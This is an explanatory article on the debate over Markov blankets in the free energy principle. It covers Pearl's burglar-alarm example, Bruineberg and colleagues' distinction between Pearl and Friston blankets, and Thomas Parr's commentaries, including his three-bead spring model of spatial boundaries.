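# Thomas Parr's reply in the "Emperor's New Markov Blankets" debate

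## Markov blankets and Parr's first commentary on them, 1988 to 2020

Thomas Parr is a theoretical neuroscientist and doctor who studies how brains model their surroundings and how those models go wrong in neurological disease. He trained in medicine and took his PhD at University College London, where, according to UX Magazine's profile *Thomas Parr*, he worked with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Friston originated the free energy principle, the proposal that any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were inferring their state. Parr later moved to Oxford, where the university's clinical academic graduate school (OUCAGS, 2025) lists him as an Academic Clinical Fellow.

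The dispute is about Markov blankets. In statistics, a Markov blanket is a set of variables that makes the variables on one side of it conditionally independent of those on the other. Friston and his co-workers use blankets to describe the boundary between an organism and its environment, and philosophers have used them to argue about where minds and living bodies end. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022, published online in October 2021), Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues objected that this treats a tool for reasoning as a boundary in the world. They called the tool a "Pearl blanket" and the boundary a "Friston blanket". Parr replied that both are the same kind of blanket, used in different kinds of model.

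Parr has written two short commentaries that are easy to confuse because their themes are similar. Both appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which prints a long target article together with responses from other researchers. *What's special about space?* (2022) is the reply to Bruineberg and colleagues. The earlier commentary, *Choosing a Markov blanket*, went online on 28 May 2020, about seventeen months before the Bruineberg article did. It responds to "Thinking through other minds", an article about how people acquire culture by Samuel Veissière, Axel Constant, Maxwell Ramstead, Karl Friston and Laurence Kirmayer.

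### The burglar alarm

Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know the third, learning one tells you nothing more about the other. In symbols, x and y are conditionally independent given z when

p(x, y | z) = p(x | z) p(y | z)

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988, in work on reasoning under uncertainty. The standard illustration is a household alarm. In the version that Bruineberg and colleagues adapt from Pearl, the alarm goes off when something moves in the house, which may be a burglar or the neighbour's cat. A surge in the electricity supply can also set it off when nothing is moving. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, have agreed to call if they hear the alarm, but John has tinnitus and sometimes calls when the house is silent.

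Draw an arrow from each cause to its effect and you have a Bayesian network. The graph is shorthand for a joint probability distribution, with one factor for each variable given its direct causes:

p(burglar) p(cat) p(movement | burglar, cat) p(surge) p(alarm | movement, surge) p(Gloria calls | alarm) p(tinnitus) p(John calls | alarm, tinnitus)

(The formula printed by Bruineberg and colleagues lacks the factor for tinnitus, which the graph requires.) Some conditional independencies are easy to see. Once you know that something moved, hearing that it was the cat does not change your estimate of whether the alarm rang. Gloria's call makes John's more likely, but only because it suggests that the alarm is ringing. If you already know that it is, her call does not make his any more likely.

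To find the blanket of "movement", keep the factors in which movement appears. All the others stay constant as movement varies, so they cancel:

p(movement | everything else) ∝ p(movement | burglar, cat) p(alarm | movement, surge)

Of the four remaining variables, the burglar and the cat are movement's parents in the graph, the alarm is its child, and the power surge is its co-parent, meaning another parent of the alarm. If you know these four, nothing else in the network can improve your guess about movement.

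The blanket includes the co-parent, the power surge, because it includes the alarm, even though surges have nothing to do with burglars or cats. Suppose that, given what you know of the burglar and the cat, movement has a probability of 0.1, that a surge independently has a probability of 0.1, and that either one always triggers the alarm. The alarm then rings with probability 0.19, and if you hear it, the chance of movement is 0.1/0.19, or about 53%. If you next learn that there was a surge, the chance of movement drops back to 10%, because the surge accounts for the ringing. If you learn that there was no surge, it rises to 100%. Knowing that the alarm rang makes two unrelated causes informative about each other, so a blanket that included the alarm but not the surge would omit information about movement.

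John's call has a different blanket, consisting of the alarm and his tinnitus. It does not include the surge, which is in movement's blanket. If a modeller added John's telephone battery to the graph, his blanket would include that too. A blanket in Pearl's sense always belongs to some variable in some model, and the modeller picks both.

### From the alarm to the organism

In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) argued that when only short-range forces couple a collection of systems, the states of distant parts must be conditionally independent, which gives a Markov blanket separating inside from outside. The inside, he claimed, will then "appear" to model the outside and act on it.

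The alarm recipe does not apply directly to an organism. The alarm graph has no loops, whereas an organism and its surroundings act on each other and change over time. The free energy principle therefore starts from equations of motion and sorts the variables, now called states, into four kinds. The examples below come from *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* (Parr, Da Costa and Friston, 2019). The last column follows the version of the equations in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022), which Parr co-wrote.

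| Kind of state | In a brain | In a single cell | Its rate of change may depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| External (η) | location of a seen object | surroundings of the cell | η, s, a |
| Sensory (s) | activity of the retina | cell membrane | η, s, a |
| Active (a) | angle of the eyes | actin filaments beneath the membrane | s, a, μ |
| Internal (μ) | activity in visual cortex | states inside the cell | s, a, μ |

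Sensory and active states together form the blanket, b. No row of the table's last column contains both external states (η) and internal states (μ), so external states can influence internal ones only through the blanket, and vice versa. Under this assumption, called sparse coupling, internal states also cannot directly drive sensory states, and external states cannot directly drive active ones.

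A Markov blanket is defined in terms of probabilities, unlike sparse coupling, which is about influences, so it requires a probability distribution. Random fluctuations affect any real system, and the distribution over its states generally changes from moment to moment. Friston and colleagues point out that a "thing" defined by such a distribution might exist only for an instant. They therefore consider systems with a steady-state density, a probability distribution over a system's states that stays the same as the system evolves. A rough example is the temperature of a room with a thermostat, which varies all day while the share of time it spends at each value stays the same.

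For the density to hold steady, the system's own motion has to offset the scattering effect of the noise. Parr and colleagues write that motion as

f(x) = (Q − Γ) ∇ℑ(x), where ℑ(x) = −ln p(x)

The quantity ℑ is the "surprise" of a state, which is large when the state is improbable. The term with Γ, the strength of the noise, pushes the system towards more probable states. The term with Q moves it along contours of equal probability. For a single variable with a bell-shaped density of variance v centred on zero, the Q term is zero and the motion is −Γx/v, so the pull back to the centre is stronger when the noise is stronger.

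Under sparse coupling, and with restrictions on the circulating part of the flow, internal and external states come out conditionally independent given the blanket:

p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b)

Those restrictions matter because missing influences alone do not guarantee a blanket in the steady-state density. Friston and colleagues define sparse coupling so that each term linking the two states must be zero on its own, which excludes cases where non-zero terms happen to cancel.

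The inside of such a system looks as if it infers the outside because both vary with the blanket. Each blanket state has a most probable external state and a most probable internal state. Suppose, in the simplest case, that the blanket is a single number b, the most probable external state is 2b and the most probable internal state is 3b. If the internal state is at its most probable value and equals 6, then b is 2 and the most probable external state is 4. In this example, the most probable external state is always two-thirds of the most probable internal state, so the internal state serves as an estimate of an external state it does not interact with directly.

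Parr and colleagues then let the most probable internal state stand for a whole bell-shaped distribution q(η) over external states, and show that internal states on average move so as to reduce

F = ℑ(b) + D[q(η) ‖ p(η | b)]

Here D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another; it is never negative and is zero when they match. F is the free energy that gives the principle its name. Statisticians minimise the same quantity to approximate Bayesian inference. Changes in internal states can shrink D, which brings q closer to the distribution that Bayes' rule would give. Active states also reduce F, and they can lower the surprise itself by altering what the senses receive.

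The mapping from internal to external states is well defined if different blanket states always have different most probable internal states. If two blanket states shared a most probable internal state but corresponded to different external states, that internal state would map to both. The descent on F holds only for averages, and it assumes densities that are roughly bell-shaped near their peaks. Within these limits, the result is general and does not assume nerves or metabolism.

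### Living boundaries

Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) already worried about that generality in *The Markov blankets of life*. Two pendulum clocks hanging from a movable beam satisfy the definition, with the beam as their blanket, so each clock in some sense infers the other. They call this "mere active inference" and reserve "adaptive active inference" for systems that can choose among actions by their expected consequences, which a pendulum cannot do. The paper's main claims are that every living system has a Markov blanket, that blankets nest inside one another from organelles to organisms and beyond, and that they need not coincide with the body's surface. For example, the water boatman, an insect that breathes underwater from air bubbles trapped by its abdominal hairs, has a blanket that includes the bubbles.

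Kirchhoff and colleagues write as though a blanket were something an organism has and can lose. They say that a cell whose blanket deteriorates "will cease to exist". Similarly, they argue that the bubbles belong to the insect's blanket because the insect could not keep its free energy down without them. Both arguments rest on what keeps the organism alive. They never write down a joint distribution for insect, bubbles and pond and derive the blanket from it, as one can for the alarm.

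The 2019 paper has a different emphasis. Parr and colleagues observe that the mathematics there fixes no scale, so an investigator may treat either a population or one individual within it as the system, and this choice changes what is inferred. If the population is the system, its members are internal states that look as if they infer other populations. If the individual is the system, the rest of the population is external and is what that individual infers.

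### "Choosing a Markov blanket"

Parr built his 2020 commentary around that shift of perspective. Veissière and his co-authors had used the free energy principle to explain how people learn a culture's norms and practices, largely by inferring what others expect. Parr took up two themes from their article, the ways of defining a blanket and the role of precision and salience in exchanges across it. He traced both to the different perspectives one might take when "choosing" a blanket.

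The most literal choice is the scientist's decision about what to study. The 2019 example of a population and an individual also applies to neurons. If the scientist treats a network of neurons as the system, all of them count as internal, and together they look as if they infer whatever lies outside the network. If the scientist treats a single neuron as the system, the other neurons are outside its blanket. They become the hidden causes of what it receives, and it looks as if it infers them. The synapses and the firing of every cell are the same in both cases.

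A toy chain shows the bookkeeping. Let a world w affect a receptor r, which is linked to neuron n₁, then n₂, then n₃, and suppose that in the steady-state density each variable depends directly only on its neighbours. (The split between sensory and active states does not matter for the point.) The same density then factorises in two ways:

p(w, r, n₁, n₂, n₃) = p(r) p(w | r) p(n₁, n₂, n₃ | r)

p(w, r, n₁, n₂, n₃) = p(n₂) p(w, r, n₁ | n₂) p(n₃ | n₂)

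Both lines are true of the same distribution. In the top line, the receptor is the blanket, with n₁ and the other neurons inside it and the world outside. In the bottom line, n₂ is the blanket of n₃, and n₁ is outside with the receptor and the world.

So the dynamics alone do not settle whether n₁ does the inferring or is what is inferred. Still, some partitions are better than others. The receptor alone cannot serve as a blanket for n₁, because n₂ would still carry information about n₁, so the blanket must include both neighbours. A scientist chooses the system, and the density then determines which variables screen it off. This leaves some room for the 2018 view, since a biologist may choose which boundary to study and then find that the organism must maintain it. Btesh and colleagues (2022), in *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing*, later objected to how flexible such definitions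 are.

Two brains can be partitioned in the same way, and the choice directly affects the subject Veissière and his co-authors were writing about. If one blanket encloses both brains, their joint activity looks as if it infers a world beyond the pair. If the blanket lies between them, each brain is part of the other's external states, so each looks as if it infers the other. Only the second partition contains anything that could be called thinking about another mind, because under the first, two people in conversation are parts of one system and whatever passes between them is internal to it. A theory of culture may need both descriptions, one for the group and one for its members, but anyone using the theory has to specify which description they mean when they say that somebody infers something.

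Precision and salience concern the system under study itself. Parr identifies attention with the weighting of sensory states by their precision, which is the inverse of variance and measures how reliable a signal is. If one sense places an object at 10 centimetres with precision 4, another places it at 20 with precision 1, and there is no other information, the best estimate is the weighted average, (4 × 10 + 1 × 20)/5 = 12 centimetres. If the precisions are swapped, the same signals give an estimate of 18. As a signal's precision falls to zero, it stops providing information about the outside and might as well not be in the blanket. Parr could draw on older psychology here, and his references include work by Hillyard, Vogel and Luck (1998) that treats selective attention as a change of gain on sensory signals.

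Salience, in his usage, belongs to data the system has yet to collect. An animal that can move its eyes has many possible future paths, each of which would bring different sensory states, and a path is salient to the extent that it promises information. The commentary cites the statistician Dennis Lindley, who in 1956 proposed measuring the worth of an experiment in this way:

expected information gain = present uncertainty − average uncertainty after the observation

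Suppose an object is equally likely to be on the left or the right, so there is one bit of uncertainty about its position. A glance that is sure to reveal the position provides one bit of information. A blurred glance that gives the right answer three times in four provides about 0.19 bits, and a look at the ceiling provides none.

Information is only part of what makes a path likely under the free energy principle. In 2019, Parr and colleagues scored future paths by "risk" plus "ambiguity". Risk is how far the expected external states differ from those typical of the steady state, and ambiguity is how uncertain the system's own sensory, active and internal states would remain even if the external states were known. They compared a creature that keeps both low to a "crooked" scientist, who looks for informative data but favours data that confirm what they already expect.

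It is somewhat strained to describe precision and salience as ways of "choosing" a blanket, because the word then covers both a decision about a model and a process in the thing modelled. A scientist who moves the blanket from a network to a neuron changes the description but not the neurons. When an animal attends to a sound or turns its eyes, however, something in the animal changes, and its sensory states come to depend on different parts of the world.

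Veissière and his co-authors answered their commentators in a single response, *TTOM in action* (2020), which went online the same day and was named after the initials of their original title. They list Markov blankets among the parts of the formalism they set out to clarify, along with entropy minimisation, Bayesian inference and the relation to enactivism, the view that cognition consists in an organism's active dealings with its environment. In the abstract, they group the criticisms by theme, without naming individual commentators, and welcome them as pointing to "useful refinements and applications of the model".

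## The target article of 2021: Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

Bruineberg and his three co-authors had all worked on the free energy principle before writing *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, and they thank Parr among the people who discussed earlier versions of the manuscript with them. They accept Pearl's mathematics but argue that, without further premises, it cannot settle where minds and organisms end.

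### A way of saving work

Exact Bayesian inference often requires too much computation, so statisticians look for the best approximation within a family of simpler distributions. In a common version, the mean-field approximation, they divide the unknown variables into groups and adjust one group at a time, averaging over the others. To adjust a group, they need only the variables in its blanket. For John's call in the burglar-alarm network, the five variables outside its blanket drop out of the calculation.

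Active inference, the theory of perception and action that Friston and others derived from the free energy principle, borrowed these methods. On this theory, an organism is like a data scientist who must work out what produced a set of measurements. In papers from 2007 and 2008, Friston and his co-workers sorted the unknowns into three sets, so the blanket of any one set was the other two. Bruineberg and colleagues regard this use of blankets as correct, if slightly unnecessary.

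They are also fairly comfortable with studies that involve two models at once. Their example is a 2019 study in which Parr, Mirza, Cagnan and Friston used eye-tracking and magnetic recordings of brain activity to compare models that people's brains might use to direct their gaze. The scientists run one model on a computer to find out which model the brain is using. Either model may contain Pearl blankets, but finding one there does not establish where the person ends and the world begins.

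### The primordial soup

"The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" argues that the meaning of "Markov blanket" changed in papers Friston published from 2012 onwards, where the blanket became part of the system under study. It compares the change to confusing two kinds of line on a map. A contour line helps you read the map but doesn't stand for a line on the hillside, whereas a river on the map stands for a real river. On this account, blankets began as contour lines and researchers came to treat them as rivers. The two names are meant to keep people from automatically accepting the boundary because they accept the statistical tool. Martin Biehl, who had pointed out what was new in Friston's usage, suggested "Friston blanket".

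Their main exhibit is the simulated "primordial soup" in *Life as we know it*. Friston simulated 128 particles, each with a position and three electrochemical quantities. Particles affect one another's electrochemistry only within a distance of one unit, and he prevented a randomly chosen third of them from affecting others in this way at all. After 2,048 simulated seconds they had gathered into a jostling clump. He then looked for a blanket as follows:

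1. Record in a matrix A which particles were coupled at least once in the last 256 seconds.
2. Compute B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA, whose three terms pick out each particle's children, parents and co-parents.
3. Use B to score how strongly each particle belongs to the most interconnected cluster, and call the top eight "internal".
4. Read the blanket of those eight from B, and call all remaining particles "external".
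5. Call a blanket particle "sensory" if external particles influence it, and otherwise "active".

The experimenter decides which particles are internal in step 3, before there is any blanket, and the blanket depends on that decision. In a row of nine particles, each coupled in both directions to its immediate neighbours, if particle 5 alone is internal, its blanket is 3, 4, 6 and 7 (its neighbours, plus their other neighbours as co-parents). If 4, 5 and 6 are internal, the blanket is 2, 3, 7 and 8. Particles 4 and 6 have moved from the blanket to the inside, although no coupling has changed.

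Bruineberg and colleagues call the number eight mostly arbitrary. They ask why only electrochemical influences count when the simulation also includes Newtonian forces, and they note that a different threshold for "connected" would give a very different matrix. The particles also influence each other in loops, but Pearl defined blankets for graphs without loops.

Friston had conceded part of this in 2013, when he wrote that a system "can have a multitude of partitions and Markov blankets". He conjectured that the blankets of living things are those with the lowest entropy, meaning that their states vary least. He also had some evidence that his partition mattered. When he stopped the internal, sensory or active particles from influencing their neighbours electrochemically, the cluster broke up, while an undamaged one held together over the same 512 seconds. The critics' account of the simulation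 omits this experiment. It is good evidence that the cluster depends on interactions among its members, but it does not justify the number eight, because Friston reported no comparison with clusters of other sizes.

The critics object most to the step after the simulation. Friston computed a matrix from a simplified model of the real primordial soup, found the blanket in that matrix, and then wrote of systems that "possess" one. Bruineberg and colleagues call this a "reification fallacy", the mistake of treating an abstraction as a thing.

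### The knee-jerk reflex

Their second example is the reflex that doctors test by tapping below the kneecap. The tap stretches a thigh muscle, a sensory signal travels to neurons in the spinal cord, and these make the muscle contract. The patient can also kick on purpose, and somebody else can move the leg by kicking it. The graph they draw corresponds to

p(d) p(h | d) p(i) p(c | i) p(s | h, c) p(k) p(m | s, k)

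Here d is the doctor's intention, h the hammer, i the patient's intention, c a motor command from the patient's central nervous system, s the firing of the spinal neurons, k the kick from somebody else, and m the movement.

Suppose the motor command is the internal state. It appears in p(c | i) and p(s | h, c), so its blanket consists of the patient's intention, the spinal neurons and the hammer. The hammer is included as a co-parent, like the power surge in the alarm network. Under Friston's rule it is a sensory state, because something external (the doctor's intention) influences it, and so the doctor's hammer becomes part of the patient's interface with the world.

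If the spinal neurons are internal instead, the blanket is the hammer, the motor command, the movement and the outside kick. The kick counts as an active state of the patient, although somebody else delivers it. Theorists must either accept boundaries like these or drop the co-parent rule, and with it the idea that conditional independence is the right tool for finding boundaries.

The graph is static, and Bruineberg and colleagues themselves call its partitions "naive" Friston blankets. More recent versions of the principle, such as the one in Friston, Da Costa and Parr's *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* (2021), add the assumption of sparse coupling. Even with this assumption, the hammer has to be part of the blanket. If it were external and the motor command internal, both would drive the spinal neurons directly, which sparse coupling rules out.

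A finer graph gives a better boundary. If it includes the signal in the sensory nerve between the hammer and the spinal neurons, that signal replaces the hammer as co-parent, which puts the boundary inside the leg. But the modeller has moved the boundary by adding a variable, and could move it again by adding the chemicals at the last synapse. As the critics note, quoting Michael Anderson, there is always some cause closer to the brain.

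The data also do not determine a single correct graph. Scientists usually prefer the simplest model that predicts their observations well, and what they can observe limits what they can model. Data from a brain scanner that measures blocks of tissue cannot support a model of single neurons. A doctor testing reflexes and a physiologist studying synapses may need different networks, and each network has its own blankets. In their response to the commentaries, the critics accepted another commentator's correction to the set-up of the reflex example but maintained that the scientist's question determines what counts as internal.

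### Inference with a model and inference within a model

Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that two research programmes use the word "blanket" for different things. In "inference with a model", someone uses a model to learn about something else, as scientists do and as organisms do according to active inference. Blankets simplify the calculation. In "inference within a model", the studied system itself does the inferring, while the scientist is a "mere spectator". The blanket is then a real boundary in that system, between the part that infers and the part it infers about.

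Only the second programme can support claims about real boundaries, because only its proponents suppose that the blanket is in the system itself. In the first, a scientist who identifies every blanket correctly learns only which variables to consult. "The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" explains why people slide from one programme to the other. A scientist can stop using a model, but Friston holds that an organism *is* a model of its environment, so the model has no separate user.

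The second programme needs a premise that connects the mathematics to the physical world, and Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish three attitudes that might supply one.

Literalism is the view that the physical world just is a network of interacting networks, and that blankets themselves exist in it. Literalists assume that reality is fundamentally mathematical. The critics nickname this view a "blanket-oriented ontology" and point out that literalists start from it, so no calculation could establish it. They later cited as literalist a phrase from Allen and Friston's *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* (2018), which says that a system's existence depends on "conserving its boundary, known technically as a Markov blanket". Elsewhere in the paper, Allen and Friston call the boundaries of a blanket "essentially relative and variable", which is hard to reconcile with a literal reading.

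Realists hold that blankets represent real boundaries but are not themselves those boundaries. The critics' example is *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* (2020), in which Palacios, Razi, Parr and colleagues refer to an "isomorphism between a statistical and spatial boundary", meaning that the two match in structure. Realists need a principled reason to prefer their mapping from model to world over its rivals. But a blanket exists only relative to a model, so they must justify the model first, and the blanket may add little once they have.

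Some realists reply that the blankets that matter are those of systems that minimise free energy. This criterion excludes very little. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg showed in 2020 that the Watt governor, a mechanical device that regulates engine speed, can be analysed as minimising free energy.

Instrumentalists say only that it is useful to model the world as a network. One page before the phrase above, Allen and Friston wrote that a boundary "can be described as a Markov blanket", and the critics accept this as a harmless instrumentalist statement. Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito are more plainly instrumentalist in *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* (2020), where they describe a blanket as a set of variables "we use to stipulatively individuate a system". Yet they also write that the presence of a blanket "induces" conditional independence. The critics list this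 among phrases that get the order backwards, since Pearl defines a blanket by that independence.

Bruineberg and colleagues find instrumentalism less problematic but less interesting, and they doubt that it matches what most people in the field believe. They quote *Multiscale integration* (2019), where Ramstead, Kirchhoff, Constant and Friston write, "The claims we are making about the boundaries of cognitive systems are ontological."

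In an earlier preprint, Bruineberg and colleagues proposed to separate "instrumental Pearl blankets and realist Friston blankets". The published version treats the distinction between Pearl and Friston blankets as separate from the one between instrumentalism and realism, since one can also be a realist or an instrumentalist about the model that an organism is supposed to use. It concludes that anyone who is a realist about science and takes claims about Friston blankets at face value needs further metaphysical assumptions to support them. This is a modest conclusion, because a boundary that appears in only some models may still be real. However, the reasons for preferring those models have to come from somewhere else, such as biology.

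### Parr's papers among the examples

Bruineberg and colleagues do not single Parr out, but several of his papers are among their examples:

- *The Markov blankets of life* (2018). They quote the statement that a blanket defines a system's boundaries "in a statistical sense", and object that Kirchhoff and colleagues never explain what such a boundary is while going on to treat anything with a blanket as a rudimentary "agent". They also include it among papers that use Bayesian networks to illustrate Friston blankets, and among those where the world itself sometimes seems to be a Bayesian network.
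- *Markov blankets in the brain* (2021), by Hipólito, Ramstead, Parr and others. It is on both of those lists, and they cite its phrase "the dependencies induced by Markov blankets" as another case of the reversed order.
- *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*. They cite it once as compatible with an instrumentalist reading and once, in a note, for the "isomorphism".
- *Future climates* (2020), by Rubin, Parr, Da Costa and Friston, and *Message passing and metabolism* (2021), by Parr alone. According to the critics, the first models the Earth's climate system as the planet's own Friston blanket, and the second uses Friston blankets to model enzyme reactions. Here the complaint is about breadth: if the formalism fits planets and enzymes, it cannot pick out living or cognitive systems.

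They also use Parr's work to support their case. They credit a 2021 paper he wrote with Friston and Da Costa for spelling out assumptions that earlier work had left unstated. They also quote the admission in *Parcels and particles* (2021), which he co-wrote with Friston and others, that "There is no pretense that there is any unique particular partition."

### "Statistical" and "physical" boundaries

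The charge against Kirchhoff and colleagues is a little harsh. Right after the phrase "in a statistical sense", they explain that they mean a partition into internal and external states, with the blanket in between, and they later illustrate it with a small graph. But they do not explain why such a partition should be the edge of an organism.

Bruineberg and colleagues find the same gap across the field. Authors describe blankets as statistical, spatial, ontological or "autopoietic" boundaries (ones a living system produces for itself), and move between these descriptions as though they were equivalent. In a 2018 passage they quote, Ramstead, Badcock and Friston's examples of blankets include the surface of a cell, the states of our sensory surfaces and "carefully chosen nodes of the World Wide Web surrounding a particular province". A cell's surface has a location and a thickness, whereas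 the web nodes might screen off one set of variables from another just as well without having to form a surface anywhere.

In the soup, the statistical boundary does look like a membrane. The critics find this unsurprising because the particles are densely packed and interact mainly at short range, so those that screen off the internal cluster tend to lie around it. Palacios and colleagues had similarly written that their isomorphism "rests on spatially dependent interactions". With suitable forces, then, a blanket can also be a spatial boundary. Bruineberg and colleagues did not work out what conditions a model must meet for this to happen, and Parr took up that question in his reply.

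## Parr's reply of 2022: the model differs, not the blanket

*What's special about space?* is about two pages long. Parr begins by endorsing the target article's "agenda of ambiguity resolution" and then turns to the ambiguous word "model". He writes that a proper definition would need more room than a commentary has, but the way Bruineberg and colleagues use the word suggests a simple one, namely that a model is a joint probability distribution. On this definition, the burglar-alarm graph is a way of drawing such a distribution.

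Parr argues that every Markov blanket belongs to some model, because Pearl defines a blanket by conditional probabilities, which come from a joint distribution. A statistician can write down a model factor by factor, as for the alarm, while a physicist can use the steady-state density of a system that changes over time. The test for a blanket is conditional independence in both cases. Parr concludes that the key distinction is between kinds of model, and suggests that a taxonomy of models would be more useful than a taxonomy of blankets.

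Parr credits the critics with beginning to draw distinctions, for instance between a scientist's model of a system and a sentient system's model of its world. He is most interested in the contrast between blankets that act as "physical" boundaries and blankets that are only "statistical" ones. He assumes without argument that "physical" means "spatial". This narrows the question considerably, since the critics were also asking about ontological and autopoietic boundaries. He guesses that they singled out spatial boundaries partly because other researchers have used blankets to address the question in Erwin Schrödinger's *What Is Life?* (1944), which explicitly concerns a spatial boundary.

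### Three beads on a string

Parr's example is a row of three beads on a string, with a spring between each pair of neighbours. A compressed spring pushes its two beads apart and a stretched one pulls them together. Call the positions μ, b and η from left to right, and let ℓ be the length at which a spring is at rest. For ordinary springs of stiffness k, the energy stored in them is

E = (k/2)(b − μ − ℓ)² + (k/2)(η − b − ℓ)²

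At a constant temperature, and in suitable units, the steady-state density is proportional to exp(−E). The exponential turns the sum into a product:

exp(−E) = exp[−(k/2)(b − μ − ℓ)²] × exp[−(k/2)(η − b − ℓ)²]

If you fix b, the left factor depends only on μ and the right factor only on η. The outer beads are therefore conditionally independent given the middle one, which is their Markov blanket. The beads' kinetic energies add terms that contain only velocities, so they don't affect this result.

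Parr then asks what justifies drawing the three beads on one line. Mathematically, the system is a single point in a three-dimensional space with one axis for each bead. A temperature, a price and a heart rate can also be plotted as a single point in this way, but nobody would say that the price lies between the other two. He answers that the beads' relative positions affect how they behave. If they didn't, he writes, plotting the beads on the same axis would be meaningless, and words like "left" and "middle" would have no use.

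The numbers in this example are not Parr's. Suppose the middle bead's position is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 4. Given that position, each outer bead's position is normally distributed with variance 1 around a point at distance ℓ from the middle bead, on its own side. Each outer bead's position then has variance 5, of which 4 comes from the middle bead and is common to both, so their correlation is 4/5.

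| | ℓ = 5 | ℓ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the outer beads | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The same, once you know the middle bead's position | 0 | 0 |
| Chance that the left bead is within half a unit of the middle one | about 3 in a million | 38% |
| Chance that the left bead is to the right of the middle one | about 3 in 10 million | 50% |

The blanket is the same in both columns. With ℓ = 5, the middle bead almost always separates the other two, whereas with ℓ = 0, all three move through one another and there is practically no boundary.

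### Three conditions for a spatial boundary

Parr lists three features that a model must have if its blanket is to be read as a spatial boundary:

1. Its covariance is "non-spherical".
2. Given the blanket's position, the variables on either side are very unlikely to be right next to it.
3. It can be interpreted as the steady-state density of a system that evolves in time.

Covariance is spherical when all the variables have the same variance and none correlate, so that a cloud of samples looks round. In the illustration with ℓ = 5, the cloud is long and thin: about 91% of the total variance lies along a direction in which all three beads move the same way. Parr, Da Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Memory and Markov Blankets*, had already explained how this fits with a blanket. Like the neighbours' calls in the alarm network, two variables can covary only because each depends on the blanket.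 The place to look is the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix. For the illustration it is

| | μ | b | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| **μ** | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| **b** | −1 | 2.25 | −1 |
| **η** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

For a Gaussian density, a Markov blanket between internal states μ and external states η corresponds to zeros in the inverse covariance matrix where μ meets η. Parr says that any non-trivial blanket guarantees a non-spherical covariance. That is right for Gaussian densities, but in general variables can depend on each other without being correlated.

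The requirement of low probability near the blanket contributes most to making the boundary spatial, but it can rule out good boundaries as well as admit bad ones. If a short corridor replaces the left spring, the left bead can move freely up to the middle bead but cannot pass it. The left bead is then often right next to the blanket, which violates the requirement, even though the middle bead is a perfectly good boundary. Real cells are more like the corridor than the springs, since the fluid inside a cell touches its membrane.

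Conversely, all three of Parr's conditions can hold even when the middle bead doesn't always separate the outer two. A spring's energy depends on the distance between its ends, not on which end is further left. Replacing b − μ and η − b in the energy with the distances |b − μ| and |η − b| makes each outer bead equally likely to be on either side of the middle one. The density still factorises and the beads still keep their distance, so the conditions hold, but in half of all samples both outer beads are on the same side of the middle one. This doesn't refute Parr, because he offers his conditions as necessary, not sufficient. A condition on how rarely things cross the blanket would handle both cases better, and he comes close to one when he writes that such a crossing should be "surprising".

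Boundaries are also easy to find on a line, because a single point cuts it in two. In a room, the left bead could go round the middle one. A blanket in three dimensions has to consist of many parts that together enclose something, and none of the three conditions is about enclosure. The web nodes that surround a province in the critics' example, for instance, could screen off the inside statistically without enclosing anything in space.

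Parr wants a steady state because it connects the model to the equations of motion used in physics, but requiring one also restricts when the blanket exists. In *Memory and Markov Blankets*, Parr and colleagues asked how a creature can remember anything if its inside and outside are independent given its current sensations. If you close your eyes, for example, you still know what was in front of you. They simulated a system with one internal, one blanket and one external variable 512 times from the same starting point. The internal–external entry of the precision matrix was zero once the system reached its steady state, by time 16, but not while it was settling. During that period, inside and outside both carried traces of the past that the present state of the blanket did not capture.

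So the same system can have a blanket under its steady-state density but lack one under the density that describes it just after an observation. This fits Parr's thesis, because these are different joint distributions and so different models. It fits less well with the idea that a blanket is an organism's edge, since a person's skin is still their edge after they hear a telephone number. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) later defined blankets over whole histories of a system instead, and these are generally not blankets under the steady-state density.

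### The missing anchor

The springs alone do not give the beads a steady-state density. If you slide all three beads a metre to the right, neither spring changes length, so the energy stays the same. Every location along the string is therefore equally probable, and on an endless string the total probability is infinite. With only the springs, the central entry of the precision matrix is 2 instead of 2.25, and the matrix has no inverse. Parr's caption lists only the springs' potential energies and the beads' kinetic energies. Since he also draws starting positions from the steady-state density, something else in his simulation presumably kept the beads from drifting away.

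Drift is easy to remove, but the method affects whether the middle bead remains a blanket. The illustration above in effect ties the middle bead to a fixed point with a spring a quarter as stiff as the others. This adds a term in b alone, so the density still factorises. Tying down an outer bead would work too. Physicists often remove drift by holding the centre of mass still instead. If the three beads have equal masses and their positions must sum to zero, then b and μ together determine η exactly, so the middle bead is no longer a blanket even though it sits between the other two as reliably as before.

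One could also drop absolute positions and describe only the two gaps, b − μ and η − b. Their density needs no anchor, but the gaps are independent without conditioning on anything, so no blanket is needed to separate them. All of these are reasonable models of three beads and two springs. They support Parr's claim that the model determines the blanket, perhaps more strongly than he intended, because some of them have a blanket and others don't, even though the spatial arrangement is the same.

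### Sensory and active beads

The blankets that worried Bruineberg and colleagues consist of sensory and active states. As *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* defines them, internal states do not directly influence sensory states, and external states do not directly influence active states. Both neighbours push and pull on Parr's middle bead, so it is neither sensory nor active.

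*Stochastic Chaos and Markov Blankets* (Friston, Heins and colleagues, 2021), which Parr co-wrote, gives a recipe for dividing up a system. It labels the blanket of the internal states "active", the blanket of the internal and active states together "sensory", and everything else "external". If the left bead is internal, the middle bead is active and the right bead is sensory, so, oddly, no bead is left to be external.

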